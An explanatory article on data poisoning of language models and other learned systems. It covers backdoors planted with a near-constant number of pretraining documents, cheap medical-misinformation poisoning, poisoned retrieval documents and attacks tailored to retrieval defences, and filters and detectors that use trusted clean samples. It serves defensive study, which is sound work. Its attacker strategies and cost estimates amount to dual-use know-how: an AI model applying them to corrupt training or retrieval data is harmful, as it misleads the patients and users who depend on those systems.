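Until recently, researchers usually assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). In the main comparison, each model trained on about 20 tokens (pieces of words) per parameter,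 so the largest trained on 260 billion tokens.

The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document started with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. They wanted the model to produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared in its input and to write normally otherwise. Hidden behaviour that appears only after a trigger is called a backdoor.

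The measure of success was perplexity, which is roughly how unpredictable a piece of text is. A rise of 50 after the trigger already meant visibly worse writing. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough at any size. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

This casts doubt on the NSA guidance's suggestion to add clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned data. Souly and colleagues also planted a backdoor during fine-tuning, a later stage of training on a smaller dataset, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. But when they kept training another model on clean text after the poisoned data ended, its backdoor slowly weakened. Clean data seems to help more when it comes after the poisoned data than when it is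 mixed in.

Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour that does little harm, and the study did not test whether the backdoor would survive the safety training that developers normally add. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) have since found, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, that a more harmful backdoor can survive later training on clean data in models of up to 4 billion parameters when poison makes up 0.1% of the data. In single runs, the backdoor also survived weakly at 0.0005%.

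Anthropic also argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any page into the training data, since someone with one guaranteed page could make it longer. Expired domains weaken this argument for datasets distributed as lists of web addresses, because someone who buys a listed domain knows that its addresses are in the dataset. Wikipedia is harder to attack, because if 6.5% of malicious edits get into a snapshot, placing 250 of them would take about 3,800 edits in a day or so, and editing limits would probably stop most of those.

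### Why overall statistics miss a fixed number

A developer might monitor a corpus (the whole body of training text) through summary figures, such as the share of documents that look like gibberish. Suppose documents average 1,000 tokens and 0.1% of untampered ones look like gibberish, for instance because of broken formatting. In a corpus of N documents, the expected number is 0.001N, and chance makes it vary by about √(0.001N). Adding m poisoned documents then raises the count by

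m / √(0.001N)

standard deviations. The next table applies this to 250 poisoned documents and the corpus sizes in the main comparison.

| Model size (parameters) | Documents in corpus | Expected gibberish documents | Chance variation | Rise from 250 more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 million | 12,000 | 110 | 2.3 standard deviations |
| 2 billion | 40 million | 40,000 | 200 | 1.3 |
| 7 billion | 140 million | 140,000 | 374 | 0.7 |
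| 13 billion | 260 million | 260,000 | 510 | 0.5 |

With the two weather stations, more data made a steady shift easier to find because every new reading contained the shift. Here the extra documents are clean, so they only add variation, which makes the poisoned ones harder to find. Detection is even harder in practice than in the table, because nobody knows the normal rate exactly. If the developer's estimate of that rate is off by 1%, the expected count for the largest corpus is wrong by 2,600 documents, ten times the number of poisoned ones.

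Testing the finished model's general quality has the same weakness. Halder and colleagues trained language models on randomly corrupted text and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The loss grew roughly as a power of the poisoned share:

loss of quality ≈ C × shareᵃ

The constants C and a depend on the model and how long it has trained. If a were 1, the same 250 documents would do about 1/22 as much damage to general quality in the largest corpus as in the smallest, although the backdoor works in both. Halder and colleagues poisoned a much larger share of the data than a backdoor needs, so applying their formula to 250 documents gives only a rough guess. A backdoor is also designed to leave ordinary answers unchanged, so a quality test is even less likely to detect it.

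Judging documents one at a time avoids this dilution, because each poisoned document looks as odd in a large corpus as in a small one. An outlier filter should easily spot random tokens, though fluent false text would be harder to detect. A filter that removed 60% of the poisoned documents would cut 250 to 100, and attacks with 100 failed in every test. But an attacker who knew the filter's success rate could plant 625 so that 250 would get through.

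## Medical text checked against a knowledge graph

A developer needs an outside source of facts to catch false medical advice that was on a web page from the start. Knowledge graphs, which record relations between pairs of concepts (such as "aspirin may treat headache"), can serve as that source. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained language models on medical misinformation and then used a knowledge graph to check what the models wrote.

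### Two thousand articles for five dollars

The researchers put the misinformation into the Pile text collection. According to TechSpot, they chose 20 topics in each of three fields: general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. They used GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to write 5,000 false articles on each of ten topics per field and kept the other topics as controls. One article was a fabricated study on the safety of opening the skull without anaesthesia, according to NYU Langone, the hospital where the lead researcher works.

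Alber and colleagues first trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 31.4 billion tokens each. One model was trained on clean data. For six others, they replaced 0.5% or 1% of the tokens with misinformation about a single field. The poisoned models wrote more harmful text about the attacked topics and, according to TechSpot, about other medical subjects.

The researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters on about 100 billion tokens, including vaccine misinformation. The smallest share of misinformation with a statistically significant effect was 0.001%, or about a million tokens. These tokens came from 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate. Tangermann, in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI’s Training Data Is Misinformation*, reports this effect as a 4.8% increase in harmful content.

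People judged the harm by reading hundreds of passages in which the clean and poisoned models had completed short openings, such as a disease name followed by "treatment" or "risks". A relative increase of 4.8% would hardly show in so few passages, so the figure probably means 4.8 percentage points. Even then the evidence is thin, because chance would produce such a result about 4% of the time if the poison did nothing (Carew gives a P value of 0.038). Because the researchers tried several shares, the true lower limit could well be higher than 0.001%.

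They also estimated that the same attack on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. The estimate assumes that the attacker must poison a fixed share of the training data, which the 250-document study gives reason to doubt.

### Why the medical benchmarks looked normal

The poisoned models scored about as well as the clean ones on five medical benchmarks, probably partly because the misinformation covered only ten topics per field and the benchmarks cover many more. MedMCQA, for example, covers more than 2,000 healthcare topics. MedQA has 1,273 test questions from medical licensing exams. If 1% of them (about 13) concern an attacked topic and the poison makes the model miss five more of those, its score falls by 0.4 percentage points. That is smaller than the chance error of a score from 1,273 questions, which is more than one point.

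On the benchmarks, the model also chooses from given answers, whereas the human reviewers read text it had written freely. PubMedQA supplies a research abstract with each question, so the model depends less on what it learned in training. Models this small probably score little better than guessing on medical exams, so poisoning could not lower their scores much.

Three common remedies didn't significantly reduce the harm either. Alber and colleagues told the model to follow evidence-based medicine, gave it relevant research abstracts from PubMed (the US government's index of medical papers), and trained a poisoned model further on 16,407 medical questions and answers. They caution that their models weren't trained to follow instructions, so the first two remedies might work better on an ordinary chatbot.

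### Checking a claim against the graph

The knowledge-graph screen checks text that a model has already written. It does not look at the training data. It works in four steps:

1. GPT-4 extracts the medical claims from a passage and writes each one as a triplet of two concepts and the relation between them.
2. A smaller model finds the closest concepts and relation in the graph, so that "lung cancer" leads to "lung carcinoma". Exact matches take priority.
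3. The program looks up the resulting triplet. If the graph doesn't contain it, the program treats the claim as false and potentially harmful.
4. If the claim contains a negation, the program reverses the verdict.

An algorithm built the graph, called BIOS, by collecting concepts and relations from PubMed papers. After removing synonyms, the researchers had 21,706 concepts and 416,302 triplets, or about 19 triplets per concept.

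The reversal in the last step handles sentences such as "aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke". The graph has no triplet linking aspirin to hemorrhagic stroke as a treatment, so the program counts the denial as true. Gaps in the graph therefore cause two opposite errors. If the graph lacks a drug's real side effect, the program flags the true claim that the drug may cause it and accepts the false claim that the drug does not.

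### Sensitivity, precision and the base rate

The screen caught 91.9% of the harmful passages. Its precision (the share of flagged passages that really were harmful) was 80.3%, and its F1 score, which combines the two figures, was 85.7%. It caught only 81.3% of individual harmful claims. Presumably one flagged claim is enough to flag a passage, so the screen has several chances to catch a harmful passage that contains several false claims.

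These figures look good partly because most of the test passages were harmful. For every 100 harmful passages, the screen flagged 91.9 and missed 8.1. Its precision was 80.3%, so it also flagged about 22.5 harmless passages, making 30.6 errors in total. The reported accuracy was 78.1%, so those errors were 21.9% of all passages. That implies about 140 passages, 40 of them harmless, so the screen flagged about 56% of the harmless passages.

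The table shows the same calculation for UMLS, a medical vocabulary from the US National Institutes of Health that the researchers also tried, and for a screen that flags everything.

| Reference | Harmful passages caught | Harmless passages flagged | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIOS | 91.9% | 56% | 80.3% | 85.7% |
| UMLS | 94.5% | 92% | 72.1% | 81.8% |
| None (flag everything) | 100% | 100% | 71% | 83% |

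Flagging every passage in this test set would have given an F1 score only about two points lower than the screen's. The screen caught more harmful passages with UMLS than with BIOS because it flagged nearly everything with UMLS. UMLS contains so few relations that no path leads from appendicitis to appendectomy, the operation that treats it.

Now suppose that only one passage in a thousand is harmful. Out of 100,000 passages, the screen would catch about 92 of the 100 harmful ones, but it would also flag about 56,400 of the 99,900 harmless ones. About 99.8% of its alarms would be false. For half of them to be right, the screen could flag no more than about 0.09% of harmless passages.

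### Applying the screen to training data

To use the screen on training data, a developer would first have to pick out the medical documents. About 4.5% of documents in the Pile mention at least one of the 60 topics. The developer would then have to use a large model to extract every claim from the medical documents, and decide what to do with the flagged text.

Throwing out every flagged document would remove almost all medical literature, because an article contains many more claims than the short passages in the test. If an article is as long as ten such passages, and false alarms in them are independent, only about one harmless article in 4,000 would pass. Removing only the flagged passages would be less drastic but would still delete 56% of the harmless medical text.

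The screen might not stop the attacker either. If it caught 92% of the planted text, the attacker could write about 12 times as much to get the same amount through. At $5 for 2,000 articles, that would cost about $62.

### What a fact store misses

The check will flag a correct report of a new treatment until somebody adds the treatment to the graph. It may also pass a text that recommends a treatment doctors have abandoned, because, as TechSpot notes, PubMed still contains papers on such treatments.

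The screen can only check claims that the text contains. An article about warfarin, a blood thinner, can leave out the risk of bleeding without making any false claims. Another can spend nine paragraphs on a vaccine's rare side effects and one sentence on the disease it prevents. Every triplet may be in the graph, but the reader still gets a false idea of the risks.

Triplets also leave out doses and circumstances. A text that recommends ten times the safe dose of paracetamol could still produce the true triplet "paracetamol may treat pain". True statements can also combine into dangerous advice. Influenza causes fever and aspirin lowers it, but giving aspirin to a child with influenza risks Reye's syndrome, a rare illness that can damage the brain and liver.

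The graph may be wrong. BIOS is built from PubMed papers, which are also part of the Pile, so a false paper could enter both the training data and the graph. Alber and colleagues consider PubMed much harder to poison than ordinary web pages because its material goes through review. In *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues investigated whether an attacker could use machine-written text to corrupt knowledge graphs compiled from medical literature.

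### Poisoned documents at the time of a question

Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation, which looks up documents when a user asks a question and gives them to the language model along with the question. A false document can then mislead a model even if its training data was clean. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* reports that, in a test of nine models with more than a million prompts, models could repeat false medical claims that appeared in realistic hospital notes. According to *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, malicious instructions hidden in retrieved documents are often a more pressing risk than poisoned training data.

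In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) showed that an attacker needs only a few documents. The systems they attacked converted the question and every stored text into lists of numbers and retrieved the five texts whose numbers were most similar to the question's. A malicious text therefore had to resemble the question and also support the attacker's answer. In the simpler version of the attack, each malicious text consisted of the question followed by a short false passage written by a language model.

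The researchers added five such texts per question to a collection of 2.7 million. The system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the targeted questions, and nearly all the texts it retrieved were malicious. When the researchers varied the number of malicious texts among the five retrieved, the attack's success rate was very high with four or more but lower when most were genuine.

Simple defences did little to stop the attack. Rewording the question before the search lowered its success rate from 97% to 87%. Removing texts with identical hashes had no effect, because the malicious texts were all worded differently. Retrieving 50 texts instead of five meant that at most 10% of them were malicious, but the attack still succeeded 41 to 43% of the time on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one text.

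*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation (2025)* offers a possible explanation: such attacks work only when the poisoned texts outnumber those that contain the correct answer. If only three of the 50 texts contain it, five malicious texts outnumber them.

### Looking for the largest consistent group

Newer defences compare the retrieved documents with one another. RobustRAG generates answers from separate groups of documents and combines the answers by voting. TrustRAG looks for suspicious clusters of similar documents, then compares the rest with information the model learned in training. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also uses the documents' search ranking.

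The system asks the model to answer the question from each document separately and discards documents that don't help answer it. A second program then marks every pair of answers that contradict each other. The system keeps the largest group of documents whose answers don't contradict each other, breaking ties in favor of the group with higher-ranked documents. If eight legitimate documents support one answer and two malicious ones support a conflicting answer, the system keeps the eight.

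In the main test, one of ten documents contained instructions to give a false answer. The table shows how often GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered general knowledge questions correctly.

| Method | No attack | Top-ranked document malicious | Lowest-ranked document malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66.6% | 31.2% | 41.0% |
| RobustRAG | 60.4% | 57.6% | 59.4% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0% | 59.6% | 65.4% |

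RobustRAG resisted the attack but gave fewer correct answers without an attack, while ReliabilityRAG lost almost no accuracy. Shen and colleagues report similar trends when the malicious document states false facts instead of giving instructions.

They prove that, with enough documents, the filter will almost certainly remove all the malicious ones if the attacker controls at most a fifth of the documents and the contradiction program makes few mistakes. For the proof to hold, the program must report false contradictions in fewer than 6.25% of pairs of honest documents when eight out of ten documents are honest, and in fewer than 1.25% when 40 out of 50 are. The program they used is wrong about 9% of the time on an ordinary test and 30% on a deliberately difficult one. Not all of those errors are false contradictions, but there may still be too many for the proof to cover the system as they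 ran it.

### Attacks designed for these defences

Attackers have a reason to vary their documents if a defence looks for similar ones. In *Divide and Doubt*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) wrote each poisoned passage in a different style and with a different argument for the same false answer. They added another passage that cast doubt on the evidence for the correct answer, without naming that answer, and presented the false answer as the result of a later or independent check. This imitated the kind of cross-check a careful reader would look for.

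The tests covered three language models and eight defences, including TrustRAG, RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG. In most combinations, the attack did at least as well as earlier attacks, and its largest gains were against defences that look for clusters or conflicts. The attackers received no feedback from the defences, so someone who could submit questions to the real system and adjust the passages would probably do better.

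*Prevented is Not Protected (2026)* tests a passage that is harmless alone and misleads the model only when combined with a legitimate document. Such a passage is hard to catch for a system that judges documents one at a time. ReliabilityRAG might discard the passage as unhelpful, but if the passage alone led to a harmless answer, it would contradict nothing and ReliabilityRAG would keep it.

The paper also questions the usual measure of a defence, which is the share of questions that get the attacker's answer. A defence that made the model refuse every question would reduce that share to zero, but the share of correct answers, which Shen and colleagues report, would also fall to zero.

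### When most of the documents are the attacker's

Agreement among documents is evidence only if the documents are independent. Suppose an attacker wrote six of the ten documents a system retrieves. All six support the same false answer, so they form the largest consistent group, and the filter removes the four genuine documents. A program that detected contradictions better would remove them more reliably. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that no defence can be both robust and accurate unless the attacker controls only a small part of what the system retrieves.

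The attacker may need fewer than six malicious documents. If only two honest documents among the ten answer the question and the system discards the other honest ones as unhelpful, three malicious documents are a majority. This is most likely with rare diseases and new drugs, because few people have written about them. *RAGPart & RAGMask (2025)* similarly objects that defences combining answers from single documents assume that the retriever finds an overwhelming number of good documents and that each can answer the question alone.

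Search rankings help if the attacker can't influence them. Shen and colleagues had web search in mind, where search companies have spent decades fighting manipulation. When Shen and colleagues corrupted several documents at once, they chose the lowest-ranked ones, and accuracy held up fairly well until 40% of the documents were malicious. But in a collection that ranks texts only by similarity to the question, a malicious text that begins with the question will probably rank near the top, so preferring higher-ranked documents would favour the attacker.

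Comparing the documents with the model's own knowledge adds a source that the attacker didn't write, at least if the training data was clean. But people often use retrieval for facts that the model doesn't know, such as last month's change to a treatment guideline. The model may also do the comparison badly. AstuteRAG, which combines retrieved documents with the model's knowledge, answered 62% of questions correctly with a small Llama model and no attack. With one malicious document at the top of the ranking, it answered only 9% correctly, compared with 37% for the same model without any defence.

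A medical system could also run the knowledge-graph screen on the documents it retrieves. Checking ten documents takes much less work than checking a training set, but if the screen flagged 56% of harmless documents, it would typically flag five or six of the ten even when none had been tampered with.

*DenialRAG (2026)* notes that the defences it tests, including TrustRAG and RobustRAG, act only after the poisoned document is in the collection. A hospital can act earlier by limiting who may add documents. This would keep outsiders from supplying most of the evidence, but Zou and colleagues note that an insider could still plant false texts in a private collection.

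## Filtering training data with a trusted clean sample

A developer can check individual medical claims against a knowledge graph, but most training data has no such reference for each item. For example, nobody can independently say what a stranger's email should have contained. A developer can often get a small clean sample, though, from a trusted source or by having staff check some items by hand. The sample shows what normal emails look like, although it can't prove that a particular email is malicious. Before training starts, a filter can discard emails that differ too much from the sample.

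### Three ways to use the sample

The simplest filter turns each item into a list of numbers, such as how often each word occurs in an email. It calculates the average of the clean items in each class, for example spam and ordinary mail, and discards any item whose distance from its class average exceeds a threshold. That distance corresponds to the residual used for weather stations.

An email can be unusual in many ways that have nothing to do with spam. A second version of the filter, called the slab filter, therefore measures distance only along the line between the two class averages. If μ₊ and μ₋ are the averages and an item x belongs to class y, the two filters discard x when

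‖x − μ_y‖ > r (distance filter)

|(μ₊ − μ₋) · (x − μ_y)| > s (slab filter)

where r and s are the thresholds.

In another approach, called "reject on negative impact" (RONI), the developer trains the model with and without an item and rejects the item if including it lowers accuracy on the trusted data. This takes a lot of computing, and a small trusted sample makes the comparison coarse. With 100 trusted emails, for example, accuracy can only change in steps of one percentage point.

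RONI assumes that poisoned items do not improve accuracy on clean data. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) reports that a defence based on this assumption performed very well against a range of attacks, but that an attacker can get around it by keeping the labels correct. A correctly labelled picture of a cat with a hidden trigger may still help the model recognise cats. The trigger does not lower accuracy on the trusted data because no trusted picture contains it.

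The third approach compares whole distributions. *Mendata* (Huang, Gong and Reiter, 2023) uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the least average distance the items in one dataset would have to move to match the other. If the reference values are 1, 2 and 3 and the untrusted values are 1, 2 and 6, only the 6 has to move, by 3, so the average over the three items is 1.

Mendata changes suspicious images instead of discarding them, so that their distribution resembles that of the reference images. It keeps the changes small enough that the images remain useful for training. Huang and colleagues report that this removed the effects of poisoning while the trained model stayed accurate, even when a small part of the reference data was poisoned. They tested it only on images and assumed that the attacker could not change the labels.

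Comparing distributions pools all the data, as the variance test on GenCast's input does, so it gives only weak evidence about a few items. If an attacker moves 0.1% of the items by 10 units each, the Wasserstein distance changes by at most 0.01.

### Thirty items just inside the threshold

Suppose a training set has 1,000 items, each a single number. The clean items average 0, and the filter discards anything more than 3 units from that average. An attacker contributes 30 of the 1,000 items (3%) and places all of them just inside the threshold. The new average is

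(970 × 0 + 30 × 3) / 1,000 = 0.09

The average has moved by 0.09 units, and the filter has not removed any of the attacker's items.

Comparing averages would catch a shift of 0.09 units only with a large trusted sample. If clean items have a standard deviation of 1 unit, the average of 100 trusted items has a standard error of 0.1, which is larger than the shift. The developer would need about (3/0.09)², or 1,100, trusted items for the shift to reach three standard errors.

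A shift of 0.09 units may do little harm, but the attacker can do much more when each item consists of many numbers. If each number varies independently by about 1 unit, a clean item with d numbers typically lies √d units from the average. With 100 numbers, the threshold has to be above 10 units, or the filter would discard much of the clean data. The attacker can then place items 10 units from the average in a single direction, where clean items vary by only about 1 unit, so 3% of the items can move the average by 0.3 units. With 5,000 numbers, the same share can move it by about 2 units. Real word counts are neither independent nor equally variable, but the calculation shows why a distance filter gets weaker as items contain more numbers.

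The attacker gains a further advantage if the developer has no clean sample and calculates the average from all the data. The poisoned items then move the average, and the threshold moves with it. If the attacker controls a share p of the data and the threshold is r, the shift m satisfies m = p(m + r), so

m = pr / (1 − p)

For a 3% share and a threshold of 3 units, this gives 0.093 units, barely more than the 0.09 units with a clean average. For a 23% share, it gives 0.90 units, compared with 0.69 with a clean average. By this calculation, a clean average is most useful against an attacker who controls a large share of the data.

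### Clean averages and poisoned averages

In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) tested distance and slab filters together on two sets of images. MNIST-1-7 contains 13,007 handwritten ones and sevens, and Dogfish contains 1,800 pictures of dogs and fish. The model was a support vector machine, which separates two classes with a flat boundary. The attacker knew the filters and the clean data, and added 30 poisoned items for every 100 clean ones, so poisoned items made up 23% of the total.

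| Dataset | Error without poison | Error with clean averages | Error with averages from the poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | About 1% | At most 4% | 40% |
| Dogfish | About 1% | At most 4% | 22% |

When the class averages came from the poisoned data, the attacker's images moved one average far enough to rotate the line between the two. The slab filter then measured distance in the wrong direction and accepted images it would otherwise have discarded.

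The results with clean averages are somewhat optimistic for a developer with a small sample, because Steinhardt and colleagues gave the filter the true averages. They also calculated that, with these filters, any attack could cause an error of at most about 7% on MNIST-1-7 and 10% on Dogfish. These limits assume that the model does about as well on new data as on its training data, and that the filter doesn't discard important clean items. They apply to simple models such as the one tested, but not to neural networks.

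A filter that knew the true averages of the clean data did not protect a set of 25,000 film reviews from IMDB. Adding three poisoned reviews per 100 clean ones still raised the error from 12% to 23%. The model counted 89,527 different words, most of which were little help in telling whether a review was positive. Steinhardt and colleagues think this made the attack easier, as in the calculation with 5,000 numbers.

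### Attacks designed to pass five filters

In the later study *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) designed attacks to pass five filters, all of which learned what was normal from the mixture of clean and poisoned data. Two were the distance and slab filters. The others discarded items that a first version of the model fitted badly, items that did not follow the main patterns of variation in the data, and items far from their five nearest neighbours. Each filter removed 5% of every class.

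The researchers added three poisoned items per 100 clean ones and ran each filter separately. The table gives the error under the filter that worked best.

| Dataset | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | 0.7% | Little change |
| Dogfish | 1.3% | 8% |
| Enron emails (spam or not) | 3% | 24% |
| IMDB reviews | 12% | 29% |

To get past the nearest-neighbour filter, they put the poisoned items close together, so that each had several near neighbours. They proved that concentrating the poison does not weaken the attack on models of this kind. If the set of items that the filter accepts is fixed, copies of just two poisoned items, one in each class, can achieve anything that many different ones can. A developer could remove exact duplicates, but the attacker can add a little random variation to each copy.

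A clean sample would help here if the filter measured each email's distance to the nearest trusted emails, because poisoned emails could no longer count as each other's neighbours. But with a small sample and a vocabulary of thousands of words, many clean emails would also be far from every trusted email.

A defence that looks for groups of very similar items, as TrustRAG does with retrieved documents, can find concentrated poison more easily. Combining it with a filter that catches items that are too far apart would make it harder for an attacker to choose how closely to group the poisoned items.

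The distance and slab filters were harder to pass because a few poisoned items hardly move a class average. For these filters, the attack program searched for the most harmful items that stayed within the thresholds. The fastest version took 27 seconds on two processor cores to find poisoned items that raised the error on Enron to 17%.

Koh and colleagues did not test RONI, but their Enron results allow a rough estimate. The training set has 4,137 emails, so the attacker added about 124, which raised the error by 21 points, an average of 0.17 points per email. With 1,000 trusted emails, an average poisoned email would cause about 1.7 extra mistakes. With 100, it would usually cause none, and RONI would accept it. The real effects wouldn't add up so evenly, because if the developer removes one poisoned email from the full training set, the remaining copies still have almost the same effect.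 Adding one email at a time to a small trusted training set would be a better test.

Clean averages would probably not have prevented most of this damage. Koh and colleagues found that 3% poison barely moved the averages, so the filters would have made similar decisions with clean ones. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning (2019)* states that, for the same two filters, a clean starting set stops the attacker from altering the filter, but the attacker still knows its rule and threshold.

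### When the clean sample contains poison

Some developers have no trusted source, for instance because all their data comes from the web, so they have to pick a clean sample from data that may be poisoned. If they choose 100 items at random and 5% of the data is poisoned, the chance that all 100 are clean is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. The chance rises to 37% if 1% of the data is poisoned, and to 90% if 0.1% is.

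Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, measured what happens to five defences when a few poisoned items get into the supposedly clean sample.

| Defence and measure | Clean sample | Poisoned items added | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency Detector, share of poisoned images caught | 99.95% | 1 in 100 | 3.11% |
| MNTD, score for recognising poisoned models (guessing scores 50) | 99.92 | 10 in 1,000 | 62.78 |
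| Neural Cleanse, attack success after repair | 18.83% | 30 in 1,000 | 62.67% |
| I-BAU, attack success after repair | 12.58% | 8 in 1,000 | 81.82% |
| MW-Net, model accuracy | 91.18% | 20 in 100 | 81.84% |

How much contamination a defence can tolerate depends heavily on how it uses the sample. One poisoned image in 100 made the Frequency Detector nearly useless, while MW-Net lost only about nine points of accuracy when a fifth of its sample was mislabelled. Neural Cleanse and I-BAU both repair a poisoned model by training it on sample images that contain the trigger but have the right labels. According to Zeng and colleagues, I-BAU adds the trigger to fewer images, so a few poisoned images with wrong labels can more easily outweigh them.

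Checking the sample by hand is only a partial solution. People were good at spotting poisoned images with wrong labels, but they still missed many. They did little better than random choice when the attacker had slightly altered the images and left the labels correct. Existing automatic methods were often worse than random choice, though they mostly did better than people on these altered images.

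Zeng and colleagues' method, Meta-Sift, searches for the split of the data that makes a model trained on one part perform worst on the other. It relies on the fact that a model trained on clean images tends to make large errors on poisoned ones. They report that the selected samples contained no poisoned items under a wide range of attacks and worked about as well as truly clean ones. The method assumes that poisoning noticeably changes the distribution of the data, so an adaptive attacker would try to keep that change small.

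Some defences work with a trusted clean sample smaller than 1% of the dataset, so a developer can choose only the items that seem safest and doesn't need to identify every clean one. But those items may all be of one kind. If the sample contained only plain, well-lit photographs, an ordinary night-time picture would look suspicious.

### What a few verified items make possible

If most of the data is bad, a developer cannot use the majority to tell what is normal. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) studies how much the developer can still learn in that case. It assumes that a share α of the data is real and that an attacker may choose the rest.

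Suppose α is 20%. The attacker could invent four groups of items that look just as consistent as the real group but have different averages. No calculation on this data alone can identify the real group, but an algorithm can produce a short list of possible averages, at least one of which is close to the real group's average. The list's length is roughly proportional to 1/α, so here it might have about five entries. If the attacker's items are similar to the real ones, they can't move the estimate of the real group's average far, and if they are very different, the algorithm can separate them.

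A few verified items can then show which average on the list is right. The number needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length, so doubling the list adds a fixed number of items. Charikar and colleagues call this semi-verified learning. The error of the best average on the list is at most about

σ √(log(2/α) / α)

times a constant, where σ is the largest spread of the real data in any direction. For α = 20%, the formula gives 3.4σ before the constant. The limit doesn't grow with the number of values in each item. In comparison, the average of ten verified items with 1,000 values each would typically be about 10σ from the true average, if the spread is equal in all directions. So even mostly bad data can add useful information to a very small trusted sample.

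This guarantee holds only if the real data has a limited spread in every direction, the dataset is large compared with the number of values per item, and the verified items come from the same distribution as the real data. The method is also less informative for some tasks. In one example of separating two classes, Charikar and colleagues found that their limit on the error was no lower than the error a model could achieve while ignoring its input.

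According to *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation (2025)*, earlier algorithms produced lists in which even the best answer was rather inaccurate, so using verified data to choose that answer still left a large error. The paper aims to produce more accurate lists, and says that the best way to combine a small verified sample with a large untrusted dataset is still an open question.

### Planted patterns and natural ones

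These results assume that the spread of the real distribution has a known limit, but nobody can describe the distribution of real photographs that precisely. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that, without such knowledge, no method can distinguish a planted pattern from a natural one. Consistent false readings on an electricity grid can look like ordinary data in the same way.

In one experiment, researchers pasted hats onto cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. The pictures remained plausible and their labels were still correct, but models trained on them tended to classify other pictures as cats when a hat was added. The untampered dataset already contains a similar pattern. Adding a small tennis ball to a picture of something else can make a model classify it as a tennis ball, though nobody planted that weakness. A filter that removes every pattern of this kind would also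 remove real information about the world.

Every defence therefore depends on some assumption about the data or the attack. Khaddaj and colleagues identify four common ones.

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| A neural network represents poisoned and clean items differently | The attacker designs poison that the network represents like clean data |
| The trigger is small or has a simple shape | The attacker uses something natural, such as a hat |
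| Poisoned items don't help on clean data | The attacker keeps the labels correct |
| Every pattern the model needs occurs more often than the attacker could plant one | Some important natural patterns are rare |

They propose a different assumption, that the planted pattern is the strongest one in the data. They define the strength of a pattern as how much the model's output changes when one more training item contains it:

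strength at k = g(k + 1) − g(k)

The function g(k) is the model's average output on items with the pattern when k training items contain it. The paper illustrates the measure with 100,000 models, each trained on a random half of a small dataset in which 1% of the images have an added red square. The filter itself uses an approximation that needs less compute, and it removes the images with the strongest pattern.

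One argument is that if the attacker's pattern isn't the strongest, some natural pattern would work better as a trigger. This is reasonable if the aim is to find the model's worst weakness. But on untampered data, the filter would presumably remove images with a useful natural pattern, so the developer still needs a way to find out whether anyone has planted a pattern.

A trusted sample can sometimes help show whether training data has been tampered with. Suppose 5% of the cats in the training data wear hats, but none of 100 trusted cats does. If 5% were the natural rate, a sample with no hats would occur only 0.6% of the time, so the developer has good reason to investigate. If only 1% of the training cats wear hats, a sample of 100 would contain none 37% of the time even without tampering. The comparison also requires the developer to think of counting hats.

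### Detecting altered inputs

A detector can also learn from clean data what a trained model's inputs normally look like. Picket, the filter for tables, flags only inputs whose corruption would change the model's answer, so harmless errors don't raise alarms. But Liu and colleagues train this detector on data that has passed the first filter, so any poison that filter misses is included in the detector's examples of normal inputs.

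Testing a detector only against a fixed attack can be misleading. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten detectors of altered images and bypassed all of them by adapting the attack to the detector.

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, explains why good detectors are so hard to build. Suppose a detector and a model work together so that, for any change up to size ε, the detector rejects the altered input or the model still classifies it correctly. It is then possible to build a classifier that withstands changes up to ε/2 without rejecting anything:

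1. Take an altered input that lies within ε/2 of the original.
2. Search all inputs within ε/2 of the altered one until the detector accepts one.
3. Return the model's answer for the accepted input.

The search always succeeds if the detector accepts the original input, because the original is within range. Every input the search examines is at most ε from the original, so the model must correctly classify any that the detector accepts.

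This classifier would be too slow to use, so the argument doesn't prove that detection is impossible. But a claim to detect all changes up to ε implies a classifier that withstands changes half as large, and researchers have found such classifiers very hard to build. Tramèr applied this argument to published detectors and found that most of the claims made for them implied classifiers far better than any known at the time, which suggests that many of the tests were too easy.

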